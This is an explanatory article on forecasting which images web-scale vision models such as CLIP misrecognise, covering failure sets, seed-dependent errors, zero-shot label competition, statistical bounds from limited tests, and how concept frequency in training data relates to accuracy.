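# Predicting which objects large vision models will fail to recognise

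## What counts as a failure, and what it would mean to predict one

A web-scale vision model is a neural network trained to recognise what images show, using hundreds of millions to billions of examples, mostly collected from the web. People use these models to sort photographs, search picture archives and provide the visual part of chat assistants and robots. Developers can forecast a larger model's average accuracy fairly well before they train it, but it is much harder to forecast which objects and images it will get wrong. Researchers have approached this problem with formal arguments, counts of training images, controlled experiments and reports from people who use the models.

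CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is an early example of the difficulty. It was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the announcement of the model, it matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard earlier network, on ImageNet, a widely used test of object recognition in photographs, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 was trained. With a small classifier fitted on top, the best version of CLIP also beat the best publicly available ImageNet model on 20 of 26 other datasets. But CLIP correctly labelled only 88% of the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which beginners in machine learning practise. People get 99.75% right, and logistic regression on the raw pixel values, one of the simplest classifiers, also does better than CLIP.

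OpenAI attributed the result to CLIP generalising poorly to kinds of images that its training data did not cover. That is plausible, but the explanation came after the score. Beforehand, the evidence was mixed. CLIP had learned to read text in images quite well, which suggested that it could easily recognise ten digits, but anyone able to search the training images for handwritten digits might have had reason to doubt it. The case concerns one five-year-old model and is no guide to how well later models read digits.

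### Four types of model

*Multimodal Foundation Models*, a 2023 survey, sorts vision models by whether they learn from category labels, captions, or images alone. Models that answer in text are a fourth type.

Supervised models learn from images that carry category labels. Nobody can label billions of pictures by hand, so companies use semi-automatic pipelines and accept some wrong labels. The model in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) learned in this way from about 4 billion images, with a hierarchy of 30,000 labels. (Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts.)

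CLIP is a contrastive image-text model. Such models have an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a long list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP was trained to identify which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets had accompanied a given image on the web. This training moves the embeddings of matching images and texts together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Training datasets have since grown, and the model in *SigLIP 2* (2025) used 10 billion images and 12 billion accompanying texts in 109 languages.

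A self-supervised model learns without labels or captions. In the most common method, a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher, which is a slowly changing copy of the student, when the two receive different crops of the same picture. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, grouped them by visual similarity and sampled evenly across the groups, which left 1,689 million. They also added some smaller research datasets. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a test of vision models on ultrasound images, includes their model as a strong general-purpose baseline.

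Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and answer in text. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) describes a typical VLM as a vision encoder, a language model, and a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. Some experimental VLMs drop the encoder. The models in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) receive squares of 32 by 32 pixels almost directly, and they learned from 19.8 million image-text samples, far below web scale. A VLM that starts from a ready-made encoder can be trained on a modest number of images and still depend on the billions used to train that encoder, and inherit whatever the encoder failed to learn from them.

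The types overlap. *TIPSv2* (2026), for instance, combines contrastive and self-supervised training in one model. But they differ in how they produce an answer, which affects what can count as an error. A supervised model outputs one of the labels in its training set. A self-supervised model outputs no labels until someone adds a classifier and trains it on labelled examples, so its errors are partly those of the classifier. A VLM may describe a wren as "a small brown bird", and someone then has to decide whether that counts as an error.

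### Zero-shot classification

Contrastive image-text models can label images for a new task with no labelled examples of that task. The procedure, zero-shot classification, has four steps:

1. A user writes down the candidate classes, say "dog" and "cat". In general there are K of them.
2. Each name goes into a template such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns the K sentences into K embeddings, t₁ to t_K, which stay the same for every image in the test.
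3. The image encoder turns the picture into an embedding i.
4. A program measures how close i lies to each text embedding, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, and outputs the nearest class: the k for which cos(i, t_k) is largest.

The list of names is thus part of the classifier. If the picture shows a fox and the list holds only dogs and cats, the output will be "dog" or "cat". OpenAI found that when the candidate labels for photographs of faces included a few offensive ones, among them "criminal" and "animal", CLIP assigned one of these to about 32.3% of the images of people aged 20 or under. With the same model and photographs, adding the label "child" lowered the rate to about 8.7%.

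CLIP's results also sometimes changed with the phrasing of the template, and users had to find a good one by trial and error. A common remedy is to average the text embeddings over many phrasings. One of the set-ups compared in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) used 80. The text encoder can be a weak point too. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes the standard CLIP version as small, limited to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and possibly unable to capture the meaning of the text it receives, and replaces it with a language model. A poor text embedding can therefore give an image the wrong label even if the image encoder worked well.

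The term "zero-shot" is accurate only in the narrow sense that nobody trained the model on labelled examples of the particular task. It is contested because it also suggests that the model recognises things that were absent from its training data. Udandarao and colleagues object that most objects in the usual tests do appear in that data, often in large numbers, and that this accounts for much of the success.

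### Failure sets, slices and regions

A model's failure set on a collection of n correctly labelled test images is the set of images that the model labels wrongly. If the failure set has m images, the model's accuracy is 1 − m/n. MNIST's standard test set has 10,000 images, so a model with 88% accuracy has a failure set of about 1,200 images. The failure set depends on the collection and, in zero-shot classification, on the list of class names.

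A slice is a group of test images that share a property, such as all images of the digit 7 or all photographs taken at night. An error slice is a slice with an unusually high error rate. A failure mode is a recurring kind of error that a person can describe, such as missing objects seen from below. An engineer can use the description to recognise the next case, collect more examples or warn users.

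A failure region is a range of conditions (say, all camera angles steeper than 60 degrees) or a part of the model's embedding space where the error rate is high. Unlike a slice, which contains only images already in a test, a failure region also includes images that nobody has made yet. Engineers can sometimes locate a region in embedding space without being able to describe what its images have in common.

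Distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train or test a model and the images it is later used on. OpenAI found that fitting a classifier on CLIP's embeddings with ImageNet's training images raised accuracy on the ImageNet test by almost 10%. But the higher score did not predict fewer errors on different images. Across seven other datasets, chosen to measure how well recognition holds up on such images, the fitted classifier did no better on average than the zero-shot one.

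### Four targets of prediction

"Can anyone predict the errors?" has no single answer, because a forecast can aim at four different things.

| Target | Example of a forecast | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | The next model will label about 90% of these 1,000 photographs correctly. | One score on the whole collection |
| Accuracy on a named group | It will label only 60% of the bicycles seen from above correctly. | Enough labelled images of that group |
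| Correctness on one image | It will mislabel this photograph. | The model's answer for that photograph |
| Kinds of error nobody has yet named | It will fail under a condition that no existing test covers, and here is the condition. | A new test, built after the forecast |

Overall accuracy is the easiest of the four to predict. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of data and worked out how the error rate depends on data and computing power. Their largest model, with two billion parameters, reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet. A developer can use this kind of relationship to estimate how many images the next model will get wrong, but not which ones.

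Simple counting shows how much remains open. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. The number of different sets of 100 failures is

1,000! / (100! × 900!) ≈ 6.4 × 10¹³⁹,

or roughly 10¹⁴⁰. Without the accuracy figure there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, about 10³⁰¹, so the figure does exclude nearly all of them. Measured in yes-or-no questions, though, it reduces the task of identifying the failure set from 1,000 questions to about 464. Knowledge about groups helps more. If a forecaster also knew that all 100 failures lay within one slice of 200 images, the count would fall to about 9 × 10⁵⁸, or 196 questions.

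The count includes every set of failures that the accuracy figure allows, and most of these are extremely unlikely, so it doesn't measure how hard prediction is. Real failures are far from random. Udandarao and colleagues found that errors cluster on objects that are rare in the training data, and different models tend to fail on the same images. Predicting failures in more detail than overall accuracy is possible only because of regularities like these.

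To predict failure on a named group, a forecaster needs some reason to expect it and enough test images to check. CLIP had weak groups besides digits. OpenAI found it only slightly better than random guessing on a dataset that required counting objects and on another that required estimating the distance to the nearest car. These results are for whole groups, so they don't show which of the counting images CLIP got right.

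Accuracy can be a misleading score for predictions about single images. If a model is 90% accurate, a forecaster who answers "correct" every time will be right on 900 of 1,000 images without finding a single failure. A method that predicts correctness image by image has to do better than this, so it should be scored on how many of the 100 failures it flags and how many false alarms it raises.

Errors that nobody has yet named are the odd case, because a successful forecast names them. They then become a named group like any other, so the hard part is thinking of the group. In *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car* (2021), Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, makes such a forecast from the way contrastive training works. Many pictures from cameras inside cars will have a caption like "a black car in front of me", whether the traffic light is red or green. Training pulls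 the embeddings of these pictures towards the same caption embedding and so, he argues, towards each other, and they lose information about the light's colour. More generally, the model learns to ignore whatever people leave out of their captions. A classifier for red and green lights built on such embeddings should therefore do badly.

Gal adds that he and his colleagues tried this with CLIP and got very bad performance. The post gives no figures and does not make clear whether the argument or the test came first, so it is weak evidence that the failure was predicted in advance. He also concedes that the mechanism is simplified, because some captions do mention the light and the model has to balance them against the rest. The reasoning is still of the right kind, because it goes from a known fact about the training data to a specific error that a reader could look for, and it needs no earlier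 example of that error. Anyone could make the much weaker forecast that some new kind of error will turn up, which is nearly always safe but does not help anyone fix anything.

How much someone can predict also depends on their access to the training data. A model's developers can search its training images for handwritten digits or traffic lights before release, but outsiders often cannot. Udandarao and colleagues could count objects in five openly available collections, but they class CLIP's training data and WebLI, the collection used to train SigLIP 2, as closed. Gal likewise complains that people who build on a ready-made model may not know how its developers chose the images and captions, and then cannot work out in advance what the model learned to ignore.

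## Why an accuracy score does not say which images fail

Access to the training images would help with some forecasts. But a developer may know every training image, the training program and the finished network's test score and still be unable to predict which images the network will get wrong. One reason is that the same images and program can produce many different networks with the same score.

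### Equal scores, different errors

Training starts from random numbers, and the program feeds images to the network in a random order. A single number, the seed, determines both. Changing the seed produces a different network, even with the same program and images.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks with about the same accuracy on held-out images, which come from the same source as the training images but are not used in training. The procedure selects networks for their accuracy on images from that source, so if many are equally accurate, the choice among them is arbitrary. These networks may rely on different features of a picture.

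In an invented example, a test has 1,000 photographs of yellow school buses and grey lorries. In 980 of them, either colour or the presence of side windows is enough to identify the vehicle. In 10 only colour works, because someone has boarded up the bus's windows, and in another 10 only the windows work, because someone has painted the bus grey. A network that relies only on colour and one that relies only on windows both score 99%, but they have no errors in common. A company then uses both networks on 500 buses and 500 lorries in a town where the buses are red. If the colour network labels everything that isn't yellow a lorry, it mislabels all 500 buses and its accuracy falls to 50%. The window network stays near 99%, but nobody could have predicted this difference from the original scores, which were identical.

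D'Amour and colleagues distinguish defects that vary with the random seed from those that the training data makes unavoidable. If the data alone caused a defect, every identically trained network would have it. Gal's forecast about traffic lights concerned a defect of this kind, since it followed from the captions. A defect that varies with the seed cannot be predicted from the data alone.

To measure the effect, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They also took BiT, a larger model that Google had trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times with different random choices. They then tested all the copies on artificially damaged versions of ImageNet's test images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

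| Test | 50 ResNet-50 copies | 30 BiT copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, mean accuracy (standard deviation) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| ImageNet images on which two copies disagree | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| ObjectNet images on which two copies disagree | 50.9% | 25.3% |

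The copies scored almost the same on ImageNet, but on pixelated images their scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so gaps of five points between copies are to be expected. ImageNet scores did not predict which copies would do best on damaged images, because the correlations were weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The spread between copies varied a lot from test to test, and pixelation is the most extreme case in the table. The BiT copies also shared their first and much longer stage of training, so the experiment cannot show how much they would differ if Google repeated that stage too.

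The disagreement figures limit how much the failure sets can differ. Two ResNet-50 copies each mislabelled about 24.1% of the ImageNet images. When only one copy is wrong, their labels differ, so such images make up at most 16.0% of the test, or 8.0% for each copy. Both copies must therefore be wrong on at least 16.1% of the test, which is two thirds of each copy's failure set. The same calculation for ObjectNet also gives about two thirds. On both datasets, then, a new seed changed at most about a third of the failure set.

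In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) repeated one training procedure 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks' average accuracy was 94.42%. One test photograph was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. Both were correct in 21.83% of runs, almost exactly the 21.97% expected if the two errors were independent. Jordan estimates that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 percentage points. The random seed hardly affects how many errors a network makes, but it does affect which borderline images the network gets wrong. The spread in test accuracy predicted by Jordan's model of independent errors implies that about 210 of a typical network's 558 errors on the 10,000 test images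 would be absent from another run. For a photograph like the first one, the best possible forecast before training is a 36.2% probability that the network will classify it correctly.

Jordan's result tempers that of D'Amour and colleagues. As long as new images resemble the old, average accuracy depends little on which copy a developer gets. The difference grows under distribution shift, though Jordan does not know why. Among 1,000 networks that he trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings.

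Repeating a full web-scale training run dozens of times would be very expensive, so there is less evidence for the newest models. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports average zero-shot scores between 38.23% and 38.70% for a contrastive image-text model trained with three seeds. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers repeated only the fine-tuning. Versions that differed only in the seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions and largely agreed on which items were hard. With the original seed, accuracy had seemed to improve as the developers added training examples, but the improvement vanished when they averaged over three new seeds. If someone compares two models after one run of each, a difference in accuracy can easily be due to the seed.

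### When a rival label wins

Even for a single finished network, a high similarity between a picture and its correct label does not guarantee a correct answer. Zero-shot classification outputs the nearest class name, so what counts is the margin:

margin = cos(i, t_correct) − the largest cos(i, t_rival)

The answer is right if the margin is positive. The margin is the correct name's similarity to the image minus the highest similarity of any other name. In an invented example, a photograph of a husky has a similarity of 0.27 to "dog" and 0.21 to "cat", so the margin is 0.06 and the output is "dog". If the user adds "wolf" to the list of class names and its similarity is 0.28, the margin falls to −0.01 and the output changes to "wolf", although the picture, the network and the score for "dog" are unchanged.

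A better model can also fail on an image that an older model got right. Suppose that a photograph labelled "ox" shows an ox beside a fence. The older model gives "ox" 0.26 and "fence" 0.24, so it answers correctly. The newer model recognises both more clearly and gives "ox" 0.29 and "fence" 0.30 (these numbers are also invented). Its score for "ox" is higher, but it answers "fence", which the test counts as an error. A forecaster would have to predict both increases to within about a hundredth to foresee this.

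In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022), Ren, Li and colleagues measured how CLIP's accuracy changes as the list of names it chooses from grows. They used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. One version of CLIP labelled 81.2% of the insect photographs correctly when it chose among the five insect names, but only 57.0% when it chose among all 100 names. Averaged over lists of increasing length, accuracy fell by 21 points on medium-sized mammals but by only half a point on flowers. In *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024), a combined score for CLIP on 31 kinds of office object fell from 85.7% to 75.4% when the experimenters added the names from another collection with 345 classes.

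Ren and colleagues traced the problem to class names whose text embeddings compete, and found that CLIP still captured the similarity between pictures and their correct names. A user can therefore predict some of these errors by computing the text embeddings in advance and seeing which names lie close together. This can show that pictures of huskies and wolves are at risk, but not which of those pictures the model will get wrong. When a VLM answers in its own words, there is no fixed list of names to check.

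ImageNet gives each picture one label, although about a fifth of the pictures show several things. If a picture shows an ox and a fence but is labelled only "ox", a model that answers "fence" is marked wrong. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) sorted the errors of 962 models. For some models, up to 60% of the recorded errors were correct names for something else in the picture. This share rose with accuracy. The number of such errors rose at first as models improved and then fell, which Peychev and colleagues attribute to the best models exploiting biases in the labels.

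These cases are arguably faults of the scoring. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) suggests accepting the name of any object in the picture. Under such a rule, the ox photograph no longer counts as a failure, but the husky still does. The scoring rule can also change the measured accuracy of whole classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) found that heavy random cropping of the training images seemed to harm accuracy on certain classes, but that much of the harm disappeared once several labels could count as correct.

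The argument about margins applies to any classifier that picks the highest score from a list. It assumes that the list and the kind of pictures have not changed since someone measured the margins. If the test pictures showed one object each and users start sending cluttered street scenes, the other objects in each scene also compete for the highest score, and the old margins no longer apply.

### What a test of limited size can rule out

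A developer could leave theory aside and simply test the network on the group of images that matters. Suppose that it labels 300 photographs of bicycles seen from above and gets every one right. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

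For 300 photographs the bound is 1%. If a photo service handled a million such pictures a day (again an invented figure), a model with a perfect test score could still make 10,000 errors a day. Medical researchers use the same formula, the rule of three, to bound the rate of side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no events does not show that a treatment is harmless.

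The n in the formula is the number of test images in the group of interest, which is often small. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images but only 50 per class, so a model that recognises all 50 images in a class could still have a true failure rate of about 6% on that class. If the true failure rate were 6% in all 1,000 classes, about 45 classes would have a perfect score by luck. The test images also need to be independent, because 300 frames from one video of one bicycle provide much less evidence than 300 separate tests.

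Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible groups. Twenty conditions, such as whether it is night, whether it is raining and whether something hides part of the object, combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. To bring the bound down to 1% for every combination, a developer would need 300 labelled images of each, or about 315 million in total.

That is the worst case, in which each combination of conditions may affect the model differently. The task is much easier if failures depend on at most two conditions at a time. If each condition holds in half of the images, independently of the others, any pair of settings occurs in a quarter of them, so 1,200 images provide about 300 examples of every pair. Conditions can be rarer in ordinary photographs. If each holds in only one photograph in ten, two occur together in one in a hundred, and the developer needs about 30,000 photographs to get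 300 examples. Simulators can generate rare combinations on demand, but someone still has to list the conditions, and any left off the list won't be tested deliberately.

Statisticians have a partial answer to the question of what the list has missed. The Good-Turing estimate takes its name from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011), met a similar problem while working on the German Enigma ciphers. Collect N errors and sort them into kinds. If f₁ of the kinds have occurred exactly once, then

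chance that the next error is of a new kind ≈ f₁/N

Suppose a network makes 200 errors on 2,000 photographs, and 12 kinds of error occur once each (invented numbers). The chance that the next error is of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%, and the chance that the next photograph produces a new kind of error is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%. The tester nearly missed the errors seen only once, so their share indicates how likely unseen kinds are.

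*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes the estimate as a test of whether software is ready for release, and shows that on average it is too high. However, the estimate is not a reliable upper bound in a single case. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the samples. Estimates from small samples are also imprecise. The worst-case error in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) implies that an estimate from 200 errors may typically be off by more than five percentage points, nearly as much as the 6% in the example.

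Image errors do not come already sorted into kinds, so the estimated chance of a new kind of error also depends on how someone sorts them. One person may group all missed bicycles together, while another may separate those seen from above from those behind railings. The second person will have more kinds with only one error, and so a higher estimate from the same 200 failures. Even a perfectly accurate estimate would not show what the new kind of error will be.

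Both the 3/n bound and the Good-Turing estimate assume that future images come from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network fails on half of all night photographs and never by day, and that one in 1,000 photographs in the test's source shows a night scene. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, and it has about a 22% chance of making no errors on a test of 3,000 photographs. If it makes none, the developer can correctly report an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for that source, but a customer who uses the network only at night gets a failure rate of 50%.

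The Good-Turing estimate fails in the same way, since *NOVA* (2026) defines it as a statement about the next draw from the source that produced the sample. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas similarly distinguish defects that users report from defects that a program finds by generating random inputs. The formula is the same for both, but for the program it gives the chance that the program will find something new, which may have little to do with the defects users meet. Likewise, a laboratory that collects errors on its own photographs learns what it would find next if it kept collecting them the same way.

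### Why forecasts of averages are not enough

Zhai and colleagues described how a vision model's error rate falls with more data and computing power. This scaling law applies to totals, in which gains and losses on individual images largely cancel, so it doesn't predict which images will fail. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that the next model will raise accuracy on 1,000 photographs from 90% to 92%. The new model may have corrected 20 of the 100 old errors and added none, or corrected 50 and added 30. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, the new model fails on 30 photographs that the old one recognised.

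A developer can estimate a network's accuracy on new pictures without labelling them. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with different random seeds on several datasets of small images and counted how often the two disagreed. The disagreement rate could have been anything from zero to twice the error rate, but it was usually close to the error rate. The method worked under some distribution shifts but not others. Disagreement does not show which of the two networks is wrong, and it misses every picture on which both make the same mistake.

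Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that language models' performance on individual multiple-choice questions is harder to predict when answers are scored as right or wrong. For each question, they measured how closely models' scores followed the computing power used to train them. When the score was the log probability of the correct answer, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in one science test. When they rescaled the probabilities so that only the listed options counted, that share fell to 40%, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The probability of the correct answer rises fairly steadily as models grow, but the probabilities of the wrong options fluctuate, and whether the model answers correctly depends on both. Zero-shot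 image classification also picks the highest score from a list, so the same thing probably happens there, although these experiments involved no images.

*Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) found some test images that models get wrong more often as their average accuracy rises. A forecast of accuracy on one collection of images also does not carry over to another. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a contrastive image-text model trained on 2.3 billion captioned images. It reports that accuracy on ImageNet depended more on the amount of data, while changes to the training method could considerably improve accuracy on harder variants of ImageNet.

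Overall accuracy does help predict the kinds of error a model makes. Peychev and colleagues found that, across 962 models, accuracy strongly predicts the proportion of errors in each of their categories, and that the share of severe, unexplained errors drops quickly as accuracy rises. A developer can use this to estimate how many of the next model's errors will be confusions between similar species and how many will be severe and unexplained, at least on ImageNet, the dataset the categories were designed for.

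## How often an object appears in the training data

A model may do worst on the objects it has seen least. Testing this guess requires counting how often each object appears among millions of training images, most of which came with only a caption from a web page. Concept frequency is the number of training examples that contain a given object or idea.

### How to count a concept

Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. In classification tests the concepts were the class names, such as "tench" or "abbey", and in the other tests they were the nouns in captions and prompts. The count had three steps:

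1. A program reduced the words in every training caption to their dictionary forms and indexed them. To find "golden retriever", it looked up both words and kept the captions that contained both.
2. RAM++, a model that tags pictures with items from a given list, estimated the probability that each concept was in each training image. The concept counted as present if the probability was above 0.7. This threshold keeps out most wrong tags but also misses some correct ones.
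3. The program kept the training examples in which the caption and the image both contained the concept. Their number is the concept's frequency.

The last step is needed because web captions often do not describe their pictures. For example, a photograph of a car park may be captioned "Our day with the tigers". Udandarao and colleagues called a pair misaligned if none of the concepts appeared in both its image and its caption. By this measure, 5.3% of pairs are misaligned in LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million pairs, and 36.5% in YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million pictures from Flickr. Flickr users often write about the occasion rather than what is in the picture. When the researchers checked 200 random pairs from each collection by hand, they judged 7% of the LAION-400M captions and 40.5% of the YFCC-15M captions irrelevant, so the automatic figures are about right.

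### The log-linear trend

The next step was to compare concept frequency with zero-shot accuracy for ten contrastive image-text models trained on four collections. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as frequency rose exponentially:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Here b is the number of percentage points gained when a concept has ten times as many examples, and both a and b differ between models. The table shows average accuracy by concept frequency for four models with the ViT-B/16 network design and one with the larger ViT-L/14.

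| Training data and network | 0 examples | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million pairs), ViT-B/16 | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M (12 million), ViT-B/16 | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M (15 million), ViT-B/16 | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M (400 million), ViT-B/16 | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
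| LAION-400M (400 million), ViT-L/14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

For the smaller LAION-400M model, accuracy rises from 52% to 71% as the number of training pictures of an object increases about a thousandfold, or roughly six points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the number of pictures of a rare bird would add less than two points, and raising accuracy by 30 points would take about 100,000 times as many pictures.

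Common concepts may also do well because the training data is more likely to contain near-copies of their test images. To control for this, Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained on 200 million images minus the 50 million most similar to ImageNet's test images. It was much less accurate, but the trend remained. This is only a partial control, because the trend covers 16 other classification datasets whose test images weren't used in the filtering. The trend also appeared in a model trained on 30 million artificially generated image-caption pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts. It held with other prompt templates, and when concepts were counted in captions alone or images alone.

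### What the averages hide

The ViT-L/14 model averaged 60% accuracy on concepts with a count of zero, so predicting failure for every such picture would have been wrong more often than right. The strict tagging probably missed some of these concepts in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on zero-count concepts than on others. That is true for the three small collections, but models trained on LAION-400M do about as well on these concepts as on those with one to ten examples.

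Accuracy can also differ widely between concepts with the same number of training examples. The CC-3M model averaged 39% on concepts with thousands of examples, which is lower than the LAION-400M model of the same design averaged on concepts with none. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different concepts, but it suggests that a model learns a good deal about one object from pictures of others, and that frequency is better for ranking concepts within one model than for predicting the accuracy on any of them.

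The plots do not show how good the ranking is for individual concepts, because they show averages. Udandarao and colleagues sorted the concepts into bins by frequency, averaged the accuracy within each bin and dropped bins with very few concepts. An appendix adds 95% confidence intervals, which measure the precision of each average rather than the spread of individual concepts around it. The intervals are wider at high frequencies, where there are more words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "bear", and more broad ones, such as "dog". The data released with the paper include the accuracy on each concept, so others can examine the spread.

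An invented example shows how much the averaging could matter. Suppose that 2,000 concepts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across a 10,000-fold range of frequency, and that accuracy rises by six points with each tenfold increase. Other influences push each concept's accuracy up or down, with a standard deviation of 25 points. For single concepts, the correlation between log frequency and accuracy is then only about 0.27, so frequency accounts for about 7% of the variation. Sorting the concepts by frequency into 20 bins of 100 and averaging each bin cancels out most of the other influences and raises the correlation to about 0.94. A developer choosing which thousand concepts to collect more pictures of can rely on the higher correlation, but the lower one applies when predicting accuracy for a single species of bird.

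Even a perfect relationship between frequency and accuracy would give every picture of a tench the same forecast.

### A test of 290 rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues also tested models directly on rare concepts. They collected 130,000 images of 290 of their least frequent concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and called the test "Let It Wag!". The median count for these concepts in LAION-400M is only 97.5. To limit overlap with the training data, they searched for pictures dated after January 2023.

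All 40 models tested did worse on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!" than on ImageNet. The paper's main text reports a drop of up to 20 points, but its full results show gaps of about 12 to 37. ImageNet accuracy did not determine how well a model recognised the rare concepts. Three models scored between 75% and 77% on ImageNet, but on "Let It Wag!" OpenAI's model scored 45%, one trained on the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B scored 51%, and one trained on a more heavily filtered collection scored 57%.

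The gap seems to be closing. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with 1.58 additional points on the rare concepts. For models trained on LAION-2B, the gap fell from 24.8 points for the smallest to 16.6 for the largest. The best of the 40 models scored 83.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on "Let It Wag!". If the slope held from there, a model that scored 100% on ImageNet would score about 98% on "Let It Wag!", so rarity would stop mattering much only when models made hardly any errors. In the table above, however, ViT-L/14 beat ViT-B/16 by five to nine points in every column, so the larger network helped common concepts nearly as much as rare ones. Udandarao and colleagues leave open how model size affects the slope of the log-linear trend.

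Rarity is probably not the only reason for the gap. The list has many bird species and types of aircraft, which are easy to confuse with similar entries on the list. It also includes ladles and Scottish terriers, which are hardly rare on the web, so the count was probably too low for some concepts. Three of the 290 have a count of zero, although the paper states that such concepts were removed.

Changing how often objects appear in training gives better evidence that frequency itself matters. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, sorted training images into groups of similar pictures, then drew fewer from the large groups and more from the small ones. Under their rule, a group of a million pictures supplies only about four times as many examples as a group of a thousand, rather than the 1,000 times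 as many it would supply under random sampling. With the same number of training examples, accuracy on "Let It Wag!" rose from 36.2% to 46.5%, and ImageNet accuracy rose by three points.

### Rare objects and rare names

An object can have several names, so searching for only one undercounts it. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, asked ChatGPT for other names for each class and searched the captions of LAION-400M and LAION-2B for all of them. They then used a second language model to discard captions in which the name meant something else, such as "Tiger Woods" when counting tigers. Because this method uses only captions, it misses objects that are pictured but not mentioned.

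Models did worse on the fifth of ImageNet's classes that were rarest by these counts than on the other four fifths. A model trained on LAION-400M scored 55.2% on the rare classes and 64.8% on the rest. With LAION-2B, five times as large, the scores were 61.0% and 68.0%. The additional data narrowed the gap from 9.6 to 7.0 points. Both models still got most pictures of the rare classes right.

CLIP versions with 60% to 80% average accuracy on ImageNet score below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake. Parashar and colleagues found that the night snake was one of the rarest classes in the captions, and that GPT-4V and LLaVA, two VLMs of the time, also failed to recognise it. This is close to a real forecast, because a count in one collection pointed to an error in systems trained on other data. But the evidence consists of selected examples, so it does not show how often a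 rare class causes such a failure.

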